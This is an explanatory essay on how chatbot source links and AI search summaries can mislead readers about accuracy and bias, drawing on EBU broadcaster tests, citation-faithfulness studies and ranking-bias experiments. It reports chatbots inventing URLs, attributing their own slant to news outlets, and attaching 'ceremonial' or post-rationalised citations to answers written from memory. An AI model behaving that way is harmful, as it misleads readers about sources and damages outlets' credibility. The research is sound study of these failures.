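Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it named a news organisation as its source but linked to a different site or to nothing. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed the main factors "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none of them to CBC.

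The test may have encouraged these false attributions. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini claimed to do so when it hadn't. People who ask questions without that request might see fewer false attributions. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

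Answers in English were significantly more likely to include at least one link than answers in other languages. Users who ask in a less common language may therefore find the answer harder to check, and they may also have fewer news outlets to compare it with.

A source link doesn't help a reader check an answer if the page doesn't exist. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all invented web addresses, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, pointed out that a reader who follows such a link on a divisive topic may think NRK has removed an article without explanation. Trying to check the answer would then have given the reader a false reason to distrust NRK.

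Other links lead to real pages that don't contain the claim. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports, but many of the numbers were in neither of its two sources. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico but used only three. The rest included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. The Finnish broadcaster Yle uses the term "ceremonial citations" for links that make an answer look researched but don't support it.

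A source link can also lead to a page that gives the claim only as someone's opinion. Copilot told the Czech broadcaster ČRo, as fact, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, and its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. A quick search of the page would find the claim, but a reader would have to read the text around it to see that it is Vondra's opinion.

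Chatbots sometimes attribute their own slant to a news outlet. The journalists found significant problems of this kind in 6% of the answers that referred to their organisation's content. For example, ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for a statement that Donald Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs, although RTBF had used neither word. Someone who knows RTBF only from such answers could reasonably conclude that it is biased against Trump.

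Links have probably become more reliable since researchers first measured them. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that in 2023, Liu and colleagues found that linked pages fully supported only about half of the sentences in AI search engines' answers. The EBU used a different measure, so its figures can't show how much has changed since then. But the BBC took part in two rounds, and the share of answers in its sample with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%.

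The chatbot answers the EBU tested are a year and a half old, though Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the results in July. Newer tests focus more on accuracy than on links. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test in which researchers asked six chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day for two weeks. The questions were based on that day's BBC reports from six regional services. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right.

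In May 2026, however, Bloomberg reported that nearly 36% of the election answers in Forum AI's test had at least one factual error. The two results can be consistent because a multiple-choice question tests one fact, while a written answer contains many. If an answer makes ten separate claims and each has a 95.6% chance of being right, the answer has a 36% chance of containing at least one error. The close match with Forum AI's figure is a coincidence, but the calculation shows why a reader may have to open several links to find a single error.

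### Links added after the answer

A cited page may fully support a sentence without having influenced it. A model can write the sentence from what it learned in training, then cite a retrieved page that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieval.) In the paper's terms, a citation is correct if the page supports the sentence, and faithful if the page also influenced what the model wrote.

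Some systems are designed to write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes these from systems that find sources while they write. A user who sees only the finished answer can't tell which method produced it.

The 2024 paper tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to base its answers on documents. The researchers took statements from the model's answers, added them to other documents and asked the questions again. If the model cited one of the altered documents for an added statement, they took this as a sign of post-rationalisation, which they suspect from the results is common. But the sign isn't conclusive, because a model that had really read the document would also have found the statement there.

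Abbas and colleagues used a more direct test. Suppose a model answers that a bridge opened in 1932, and the retrieved pages give the same year. The researchers change the year to 1957 on every page and ask again. The model used the pages if it now answers 1957, and relied on what it learned in training if it still answers 1932.

Using this method, they tested six open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% in the smallest model to 15.7% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The four largest models attached links to between 89% and 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to answers taken from the pages. So a reader can infer almost nothing from a link about whether the model used the page.

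In the experiment, a reader who opened one of these links would have noticed the problem, because the year on the altered page no longer matched the answer. In ordinary use, the page is unaltered, so the reader finds 1932 there and can't tell that the answer came from memory. Programs that judge whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory, even when the passage contained the altered year.

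The rates depend heavily on the size of the change. For one model with about 7 billion parameters, moving the date by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6%, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. Ignoring a page with an absurd date is somewhat reasonable, so the lower figure is probably closer to what matters for readers. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model gave both the altered date and the one it had learned in training, and flagged that the source seemed wrong.

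Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained by rewarding correct answers. None was more faithful than the model it came from, and one was slightly less faithful. This makes sense because a model earns the reward for a correct answer whichever page it cites.

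Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, traced the parts of Llama 3.1 that determine whether it adds a citation, and found that they rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the page refer to the same person or place. If other models work similarly, a sentence giving the death toll of the Nuseirat airstrike could get a link to a page that mentions Nuseirat but isn't the source of the figure.

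Nobody knows how often the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini do this. Most of the models in these experiments are far smaller, and the questions were mainly about settled facts. Post-rationalisation should be rarer for breaking news, since the training text doesn't cover events that happened after the model was trained. It is more likely when someone asks for the background to a long conflict, which the training text covers in detail.

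For a single fact, it often makes little difference whether the model took the fact from the linked page. If a reliable report gives a death toll of five, it is evidence for five deaths however the model arrived at its number. Abbas and colleagues say that a page cannot confirm a claim it did not produce, but this seems too strong.

Post-rationalisation matters more for bias, because the model picks a page that matches the answer it already had. Suppose a model learned in training that an airstrike killed five people, and it then retrieves five reports, one giving the death toll as five and four giving it as nine. If it writes "five" and links to the report that matches, the link does support the answer, and a reader who opens it will be reassured. The reader would learn about the disagreement only by finding the other four reports, which the answer doesn't link to.

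The same process can hide where a claim came from. If a model learned a claim from a Chinese government script and then links to a foreign newspaper that repeats it, the linked page supports the claim, but the reader has no reason to suspect that it came from a government script.

### How often readers open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked a source inside it in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%, according to Slashdot's account of the findings. Without an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

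The summaries may not account for the whole difference between 8% and 15%, because Google doesn't add them at random. Questions that a short paragraph can answer may be more likely to get a summary and also need fewer clicks. Pew also looked at searches of every kind, many of them unrelated to news.

Even without an AI summary, people clicked a result in only 15% of visits. Someone who opens several pages and compares them is a fairly unusual search user, so it would be unfair to compare the average chatbot user with that person.

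Surveys give much higher numbers. The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries and territories how often they click through to the original source of the news they get. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so around four in nine chatbot news users say they regularly open the sources.

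Other surveys are less encouraging. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports a British survey for a publishers' organisation in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click links. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often click the links, and 37% said they sometimes do.

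These answers are hard to reconcile with Pew's 1%. Even if the 33% clicked on only one visit in five and nobody else ever clicked, the rate would be almost 7%. The surveys covered different countries, and heavy users may click less, but people probably also overstate how often they check. The Reuters Institute warns that respondents may misremember or give the answer that sounds more responsible.

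People who open links from chatbots often do so to check the answer. The Decoder quotes Reuters Institute figures showing that 44% of them want to verify the facts and 43% want to check the source, both far higher than for people who come from search engines or social media. So links do help some users check an answer, but they are a minority who are already suspicious.

For everyone else, the links may mainly make the answer look more trustworthy. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on a large, representative US sample. Adding links to AI answers significantly increased people's trust in them, even when the links were wrong or invented. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that people trusted a chatbot's answer more when it had citations.

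A false reference is easy to expose, so a named source is a reason to trust a claim more, but only if enough people check. A chatbot company loses little from a bad link that nobody opens, while a credible-looking list of sources makes its product more convincing.

Li and Aral also found that, on average, people trusted AI search less than traditional search, so they don't believe whatever a machine writes. People with greater trust in AI search clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. Clicking is therefore an imperfect measure of checking, because some people may open a page out of interest and never compare it with the answer.

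### What accurate links leave out

A chatbot might give the first of the two answers about the rent cap, which covers the 3% limit, the slower rise in rents and the number of tenants. If it links each sentence to the right page of the city's housing statistics, a careful reader can open all three pages and find every number.

The check has worked, but the reader still doesn't know about the fall in building applications or the flats that landlords sold. The answer mentions neither fact, so there is nowhere to attach a link.

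The difference is between two fractions:

support = sentences that the linked pages support / all sentences in the answer

coverage = important facts in the answer / all important facts

If the five facts in the two rent-cap answers are the ones that matter, this answer has 100% support and 60% coverage. A reader can measure support by opening the links. To measure coverage, the reader would need to know how many important facts there are, and a reader who knew that would have little need for the answer. Coverage is harder to measure even for experts, because people can disagree about which facts are important.

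The EBU's results suggest that good sourcing and adequate context don't always go together in real answers. Copilot had one of the lowest rates of source problems, at 15%, but the highest rate of missing context, at 23%. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers. A shorter answer has fewer claims to support but leaves out more facts. Gemini had very poor sourcing but was no more likely to lack context than ChatGPT or Perplexity.

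An answer can omit a fact because its sources do, and then opening the links won't reveal the omission. When RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two pages from the Kremlin and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. According to RTBF's journalist, these sites don't mention that Putin owes the length and number of his terms to two changes to the Russian constitution, and Gemini's answer didn't mention the changes either.

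The links were still useful, because anyone who noticed that all three belonged to the Russian government had good reason to look elsewhere. That reason would have been much weaker if Gemini had added a link to a respected newspaper that also left out the constitution.

Opening a link helps most when the chatbot leaves out something its source reports. For example, an answer might mention only the dead commander but link to the report about the family next door. However, readers have little reason to open a second link once the first has confirmed the answer.

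Answers can also leave out different things for different audiences. When asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told the French-language Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told VRT in Belgium that the main target was the European Union. These examples show how an answer could rely on real national reporting and still give a narrow view of a worldwide dispute. They don't show that location or language caused the difference, because the chatbots were different and were instructed to use different broadcasters.

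Chatbots can present an outlet's lack of coverage as a claim by that outlet. The Georgian public broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and answered that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not. If GPB had avoided the story for political reasons, the answer would have presented that omission as a denial by GPB.

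Perplexity also made the opposite mistake. It told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject. A reader who believed this would wrongly think RTP had not covered it. An answer that says an outlet published nothing has no article to link to, so the reader would have to search RTP's website to check it.

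## Hidden bias in a ranked list and in a single answer

An ordinary search about the rent cap would probably show the fall in building applications on the first page, because the results come from publishers with different interests. But the order of the results can still be biased, and few people in experiments reported noticing it.

### What a results page reveals

Suppose the first page of search results includes a tenants' union, a landlords' association, a local newspaper and the city's housing office. The union's headline is about slower rent increases, and the association's is about cancelled building projects. Someone who opens neither page can still see that the two groups disagree, roughly what about, and which side each is on. Someone reading a chatbot's answer learns this only if the answer includes it.

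If a landlords' association calls a rent cap a "rent freeze" in a headline, a reader who sees it in search results can attribute the exaggeration to the association. A chatbot that has read the page may repeat "freeze" as if it were a neutral description, or it may write "cap", which is more accurate but removes a clue about whose account it is following.

A list also makes it obvious that there is more to read. The reader can scroll down, open the second page or search again with other words. A chatbot's answer looks complete, even when it comes with a list of sources.

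| What the reader can see | List of results | Chatbot answer with links |
|---|---|---|
| Who published an account | The name beside each headline | The name behind each link |
| Disagreement | Differing headlines | Only what the model mentions |
| Order | The ranking, but not the reasons for it | The order of the model's own sentences |
| Less prominent accounts | Lower results and later pages | Usually nothing |
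| Whose wording it is | The publisher's | The model's, except in quotations |

Headlines are a poor source of facts. Editors write them to attract readers, and the extract underneath may stop before an important qualification. Someone who only skims a results page may be worse informed than someone who reads a careful summary. Ten links can also lead to fewer than ten independent accounts, because many newspapers reprint the same news agency's report.

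### Looking up a source

Media literacy teachers advise people who find an unfamiliar site to leave it and look up what others have written about it, a technique called lateral reading. This usually works better than studying the site itself, because the owners control how the site describes them and can easily make it look professional.

For example, a voter who looks up the Alaska Independent can find the *Juneau Independent*'s reporting on the group behind it. This takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of Alaskan politics.

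In lateral reading, readers check a source by looking up what others say about it. To do this they need the source's name, which a chatbot answer without links may not give. If the answer has links, readers can look up each outlet, but five links take five searches. Even then, they have checked only the outlets, not which facts the model chose from them.

The reader could look up the chatbot's reputation instead, but that helps less in judging its next answer, because a chatbot's slant can change with the topic or the language of the question. A newspaper's reputation is a fairly good guide to its next article, since the same editors apply much the same standards to all its articles.

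Lateral reading may also be rare, since hardly any of the people CNTI interviewed could explain how to judge an outlet's credibility. It usually starts with a search engine, so it works only if the ranking brings up honest accounts of the source.

### How a ranking can hide bias

Search companies keep most of their ranking rules secret, partly to stop websites from exploiting them. Users can see which result comes first but not why, and they rely heavily on the order. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, 32.5% went to the first result, 17.6% to the second, and only 8.5% to results beyond the first page.

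The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson cited these figures in their 2015 paper, which reported the best-known experiments on biased rankings. Epstein reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023) as part of his testimony to the US Senate.

Participants read short biographies of the two candidates in the 2010 Australian election, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and said which one they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to search on a mock search engine before voting again. Everyone got the same 30 real search results about the election, six to a page, and only the order differed. One group saw the results most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw results that alternated between the two candidates.

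In some versions of the experiments, Epstein and Robertson disguised the slant by moving one result favoring the other candidate up to third or fourth place. The last experiment took place in India during the 2014 election, with undecided voters and three real candidates. The five experiments had 4,556 participants.

| Experiment | Participants | Rise in the favoured candidate's supporters | Participants who showed no awareness of bias |
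|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, undisguised | 102 | 48.4% | 75% |
| San Diego, fourth result swapped | 102 | 63.3% | 85% |
| San Diego, third result swapped | 102 | 36.7% | 100% |
| United States, online, third result swapped | 2,100 | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| India | 2,150 | 10.6% | 99.5% |

In the first experiment, which illustrates the third column, 31 of the 68 people in the two slanted groups supported the favoured candidate before searching and 46 did afterwards. The number of supporters rose by 48%, but the additional 15 were only 22% of the people in those groups.

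Zweig objects in *Watching the watchers* that this measure adds together shifts towards rival candidates, although a real search engine could favour only one of them at a time. The objection seems slightly too harsh for a two-way race, because the measure also adds together the candidates' starting numbers. If each candidate starts with 50 of 100 voters, a 37% rise gives the favoured one about 68 and a lead of 37 points. Epstein and Robertson also describe the percentage as the proportion of undecided voters whom a ranking can sway, which is misleading because only 18 or 19 of the 100 voters in this example change sides.

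A simpler way to judge the effect is to compare how the groups voted after searching. In the American online experiment, Gillard got 70% of the votes when the ranking favoured her, 54% when the results alternated and 33% when the ranking favoured Abbott. This is a very large difference, given that only the order of the results changed.

In India, by contrast, the favoured candidates gained a net 77 supporters among 2,150 participants, or 3.6%. Zweig puts the effect at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate, and criticises two widely quoted figures that are much higher. According to Zweig, the claim that rankings can shift "20% or more" of undecided voters comes from the Indian experiment, where the result rose from 10.6% to 19.8% when Epstein and Robertson excluded 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. The other figure, 80%, is the result for moderate Republicans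 in the American online experiment. Zweig points out that researchers who examine enough subgroups will find an extreme result in one by chance.

The Indian voters already knew the candidates well, which probably explains much of the difference. Most of the Americans knew almost nothing about Gillard or Abbott, and presumably little about Australian news outlets, so the outlets' names can't have helped them much. The rise was 19% among the few Americans who said they were familiar with the candidates, compared with 39% among the rest. Background knowledge seems to protect people from a biased ranking even when they don't notice the bias.

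The last column of the table probably overstates how many people missed the slant. Participants counted as aware only if they said something about the rankings had "bothered" them and then wrote a comment suggesting they had noticed bias. Somebody who noticed the slant but didn't mind it would count as unaware. Epstein and Robertson didn't ask about bias directly because the question might have prompted people to report it, and they accept that they probably undercounted the people who noticed.

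Noticing the bias did not protect people either. In the American online experiment, support for the favored candidate rose 45% among people who noticed the bias and 36% among those who didn't. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust rankings so much that they take visible bias as a sign that the favored candidate is better. A simpler explanation is that people who read more of the slanted pages had more chance both to notice the slant and to be persuaded by it.

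*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, suggests that people learn to trust the top result because most searches are for simple facts and the right answer is usually at the top. Epstein tested this by putting the answers to simple questions at random places in the list, and biased rankings then had less influence. If he is right, chatbots may gain the same trust, since they also answer most simple questions correctly.

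The experiments measure what a biased ranking could do, not whether any search engine has one. Google has denied re-ranking results to manipulate users, according to Communications of the ACM. Outsiders would find this denial hard to check because Google can show different people different rankings. A ranking could also favour one side without anyone intending it, for example because that side publishes more.

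Further experiments support the basic finding. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* is a close replication that extends it to non-political topics. But much of the evidence comes from Epstein's own group. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a paper on voice assistants and answer boxes, cites six partial or full replications by other teams. One appeared in 2014, before the original, and another measured the political slant of Google's news boxes. Three of the six are about vaccination or medical treatment, so they provide little evidence about votes.

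### One answer instead of a list

The 2022 paper also tested what happens when people get an answer instead of a list. The researchers had 1,138 Americans choose questions about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, two candidates in Australia's 2019 election, to ask a simulated voice assistant. The table compares the results with those of a separate experiment in the same paper, which used a slanted list of search results.

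| What participants received | Rise in the favoured candidate's supporters | Participants who reported bias |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted list of results | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| One slanted spoken answer | 43.8% | 4.9% |
| Four slanted spoken answers | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| Six slanted spoken answers | 65.8% | 40.7% |
| Six spoken answers, one favouring the other candidate | 50.0% | 7.1% |

About 5% of people who heard a single answer reported bias, compared with about 20% of those who used the slanted list. This is some of the most direct evidence for Steinert and Kazenwadel's claim that bias is harder to identify in a chatbot's answer. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different elections and the answers were spoken.

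With six slanted answers, however, the share who reported bias was twice as high as with the list. A person who hears only one answer has nothing to compare it with, but six answers that all favour Morrison start to look suspicious. When one of the six favoured the other candidate, only 7% reported bias. Real chatbots seem to lean one way most of the time but not always, so their bias could be very hard to detect.

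The whole list was more persuasive than the single answer, though the first two rows don't show this. On a finer scale of voting preference, the list moved people by 0.56 standard deviations and the single answer by 0.42. The answers also did more than select or order facts. One of them, citing only "recent media reports", said that Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. Other participants heard the same answer with the names swapped, so at least one group heard something false. Someone who believes the answer and knows nothing else about the two men has a sensible reason to change their vote.

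Noticing bias may protect people better from a slanted answer than from a slanted list, but the results are inconsistent. Among people who heard four slanted answers, the rise was 22% for those who reported bias and 75% for those who did not. Among people who heard six, the rises were 63% and 67%.

Epstein and colleagues also tested answer boxes, the short extracts that Google has placed above some results since 2014. When a slanted box appeared above balanced results, support for the favoured candidate rose by 38.6%. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of participants who reported bias, about one in eight and about one in five. The boxes were much blunter than a typical AI summary. One, for example, began by stating that Gillard was the better candidate.

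Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They gave 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the rest had none. The summaries moved attitudes towards the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the 0.26 that Epstein and colleagues measured for the slanted answer box on their finer scale.

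Summaries about harms also changed people's support for related policies and what they said they intended to do, while summaries about benefits had no statistically significant effect on either. Overall, a summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, although the difference was clear only for summaries about harms. So position matters for AI summaries as well as for links. But Xu and colleagues measured persuasion, and some participants may have recognised that a summary was one-sided and still found it informative.

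### What people ask and what they learn

A user can also introduce bias through the question. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) compared chat-based search with ordinary search on universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities and student debt cancellation. In the first of two experiments, 115 Americans made at least three searches on one of these topics and then wrote a short essay about it. One group used a list of results, another a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third the same chatbot with links to its sources.

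All three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. The researchers told the chatbot to be neutral. Differences between the groups should therefore come from how people used the systems and how the systems presented the documents, not from an unbalanced set of documents.

The researchers sorted the queries by whether participants were looking for support for their existing view. For example, someone who favours federal funding for sanctuary cities might ask, "What are the benefits of giving federal funding to sanctuary cities?" The researchers then took the share of queries in which participants looked for support for their own view and subtracted the share in which they looked for the opposite view.

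| Measure | List of results | Chatbot | Chatbot with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net share of queries that looked for support | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Net share of essay sentences that supported the writer's view | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Extra agreement with an article on the participant's own side (5-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Chatbot users asked more one-sided questions, and links made no difference. People may express their opinions more when they write full sentences to a chatbot than when they type a few keywords into a search box. The effect was modest in absolute terms. Each person made about three and a half queries, so a net 15% is roughly one extra one-sided question for every two people.

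The groups did not differ in how much their attitudes changed or in how one-sided their essays were. Sharma and colleagues think the balanced answers may have made up for the one-sided questions. However, when participants later read one article for their view and one against it, the chatbot users favoured the article on their own side more strongly. Each group had only about 38 people, so this result needs a larger replication. A second experiment, with 213 people, found that a chatbot biased towards the user's own view made users' questions even more one-sided.

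These findings suggest that the wording of a question can leave a reader with a one-sided picture, even if neither the outlets nor the model is biased. A tenant who asks how the rent cap has helped renters may get a fair answer to that question and never learn about the fall in building applications. Searching for the same question could also return mostly favourable pages, but searching for only "rent cap" and the city's name is more likely to return both favourable and unfavourable ones.

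Another trial is more favourable to chatbots. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,147 people in Britain how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Participants then researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and rated the statements again.

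In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, research with a chatbot increased people's belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones by about as much as research with a search engine did, and the chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner. The institute concludes that chatbots left people better informed. This is good evidence against the fear that people who switch from search to chatbots will believe more falsehoods about well-known political issues.

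The trial doesn't quite establish that the two tools are equally good. The estimated difference was 0.02 on a scale where the effect of doing the research was 0.26, but the plausible range ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and the range exceeds that limit both ways. Chatbots could therefore have been about a third less effective than search, or about 50% more effective.

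More importantly, a test of factual knowledge can't detect a slanted selection of facts. Either of the two answers about the rent cap would improve a reader's score. The trial also measured political views, and researching with either tool moved participants towards progressive positions by about the same amount. This shift could come from the facts themselves or from a slant that search results and chatbots share, and comparing the two tools can't show which.

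In a further study with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people believed. This seems to conflict with the 2024 experiments, in which secretly biased chatbots changed people's opinions and budget decisions. One possible reason is that the opinion experiment used unfamiliar topics, whereas most British adults have already heard a lot about immigration and Covid. If so, a chatbot's slant matters most for subjects like a distant airstrike or an obscure candidate, which the trial didn't cover.

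Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults after the 2024 election. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 62% considered the chatbots politically neutral. This fits the idea that chatbots appear objective, although the survey can't show whether these users were wrong.

### Searching in different languages

The language of a question also affects classical search, and more directly. A search engine matches the query with the words on a page, so a question in Turkish brings up mostly Turkish pages. Turkish news reports on Turkish airstrikes almost never gave a death toll, so somebody who searches only in Turkish may not find one and may have to search in Kurdish or English.

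The language effect is therefore probably not unique to chatbots, and it may be larger in search. A chatbot answering in Turkish can draw on English text, which a search engine leaves out if it returns only Turkish pages.

Search results and chatbot answers differ more clearly in how much of the effect the user can see. In an earlier example, local text favoured account B over account A by 80 to 20. If ten search results reflected that split, two would give account A, and a reader who scrolled down might notice the disagreement. A chatbot would usually give only one account. Someone reading a Turkish newspaper also knows that it is Turkish, whereas a chatbot user may assume that the language affects only the wording of the answer, as it does in the Turkish and English versions of a manual.

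This argument is based on how the two systems work. A direct test would enter the airstrike questions into a search engine in all four languages and record the death tolls on the pages it returns.

### Google's answers above the links

Someone who searches Google in late 2026 may not see a list of links first. In August, Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses*, reported a test in which the AI Overview opened as a much fuller answer without the user having to click "Show more". Three days later, Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, described the same thing for some desktop searches. The expanded answer takes up a lot of space above the websites and ends with an "Ask anything" box that leads to the conversational AI Mode.

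This page still has links below the answer, so in principle it could be easier to check than either a chatbot or a classical search engine. A reader could compare the answer about the rent cap with the headlines from the tenants' union and the landlords' association. But the longer the answer, the further the reader has to scroll to see those headlines. In one experiment by Epstein and colleagues, even a short answer box reduced the average number of results people opened from 4.25 to 3.35.

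Some ordinary-looking links at the bottom of Google's AI Overviews open AI Mode with a follow-up question, as Schwartz found in September (*Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages*, 2026). A reader who clicks one to check the answer gets more AI-written text instead of a web page.

Google has also made changes in the other direction. Budaraju (2026), in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, announced clearer links and more context about sources in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Li (2026), in *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*, describes this as part of a continuing effort to make links more prominent. More context could make lateral reading quicker if it shows who is behind an unfamiliar site, but it can't add the headlines of pages that the model left out.

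Someone who doubts ChatGPT's account of the rent cap and checks it on Google may now see an answer from one of Google's own models first. If both models leave out the same facts, their agreement will look like confirmation. To check the account independently, the reader has to scroll past Google's answer and open the pages below it.

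## How users, researchers and regulators can check chatbots for bias

A person with an ordinary chatbot account can learn a good deal about one answer in ten minutes, but not whether the chatbot leans one way in general. Measuring a general lean takes many repeated questions under controlled conditions, which is practical for researchers but not for most users.

### What one person can try

Someone who wants to know what a city's rent cap has done can ask a chatbot that neutral question, then ask how the cap has helped renters and how it has hurt them. Asking each question in a new chat keeps the model from taking its earlier answers into account. The favourable and unfavourable answers should differ because the questions do, so the useful comparison is between each of them and the neutral answer. If the neutral answer contains everything from the favourable one and nothing important from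 the unfavourable one, it was slanted, at least on that occasion.

Asking for the strongest opposing account is probably the best quick check for omissions. The user can ask what a well-informed critic of the cap would say and which figures the critic would use, without knowing in advance what is missing. A chatbot will write such a case against almost anything, though, so a fluent objection doesn't show that the first answer was unfair. The facts in the objection matter more, because the user can look them up.

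Asking a chatbot the same question in another language works best for facts such as a death toll, because if the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence of accuracy, since both may draw on the same English text.

Comparing chatbots has a similar weakness. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations from three companies to score 40 actions by recent American presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). When two configurations scored the same action on the same day, one called it harmful and the other beneficial in only 4.3% of cases. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with averages of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second.

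A Republican who put these questions to different companies' chatbots would have received nearly the same answers and found little reassurance in them. Vasilyev warns that models trained on similar text may share errors and that no reference answer exists to check them against. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, had also helped to choose the actions. Users can compare chatbots to find answers that need further checking, but agreement is weak evidence that the answers are unbiased.

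Of these checks, only opening the sources takes the user outside the chatbot. The links cover only what the answer includes, so the user also needs a separate search to look for omissions.

### Why a chatbot's account of its own slant is weak evidence

A chatbot cannot reliably explain whether or why its answer was biased. Its explanation is only more generated text, since the model has no record of where its answer came from. The wording of the question also influences the reply. A user who asks "Why did you leave out the landlords' side?" will probably get an apology and a plausible reason, whether or not that reason had anything to do with the omission.

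A chatbot's denial that it has political beliefs does not show that its answers are unbiased. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the American think tank Brookings describes giving two political quizzes to seven chatbots. Gemini repeatedly refused to answer on the grounds that an AI has no political beliefs. Even if that is true, its answers about the news could still be slanted, because a slant can come from the sources.

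A model may also have no single political lean. Grok scored further right than in earlier tests on one of the Brookings quizzes but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) found a similar inconsistency in models' answers before the 2024 American election. Many models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers inferred predictions from the models' answers to exit-poll questions. The answers to some questions implied a win for Harris, and the answers to others implied a win for Trump.

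Vasilyev collected some evidence on self-reports by asking the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date their training text ends. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it rated proposed reforms as less contested, so the self-report seems to have reflected a real change in the service. Claude Opus 5 also changed for several days, scoring far more actions as neutral, but gave the same cutoff throughout. If a model's self-report can stay the same through such a change, there is little reason to rely on self-reports for something as hard to define as slant.

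### How many answers a check needs

Suppose that a chatbot's answers to some question favour one side half the time and the other side half the time. One answer will look partisan whichever way it falls. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, shows how slowly the picture improves with repetition:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of answers that favour one side, and n is the number of answers. With p at 0.5 and ten answers, the margin is 0.31, or 31 percentage points either way. When comparing two languages, the margin is about 1.4 times as large because both rates are uncertain.

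| Answers collected | Margin for one rate | Margin for the gap between two languages, with this many answers in each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 44 points |
| 25 | 20 points | 28 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 7 points |

The formula is only approximate for ten answers, but an exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. A perfectly balanced chatbot will produce a split of seven to three, or a more lopsided one, about 34% of the time, so a user who sees seven answers out of ten favour the tenants has very little evidence of bias.

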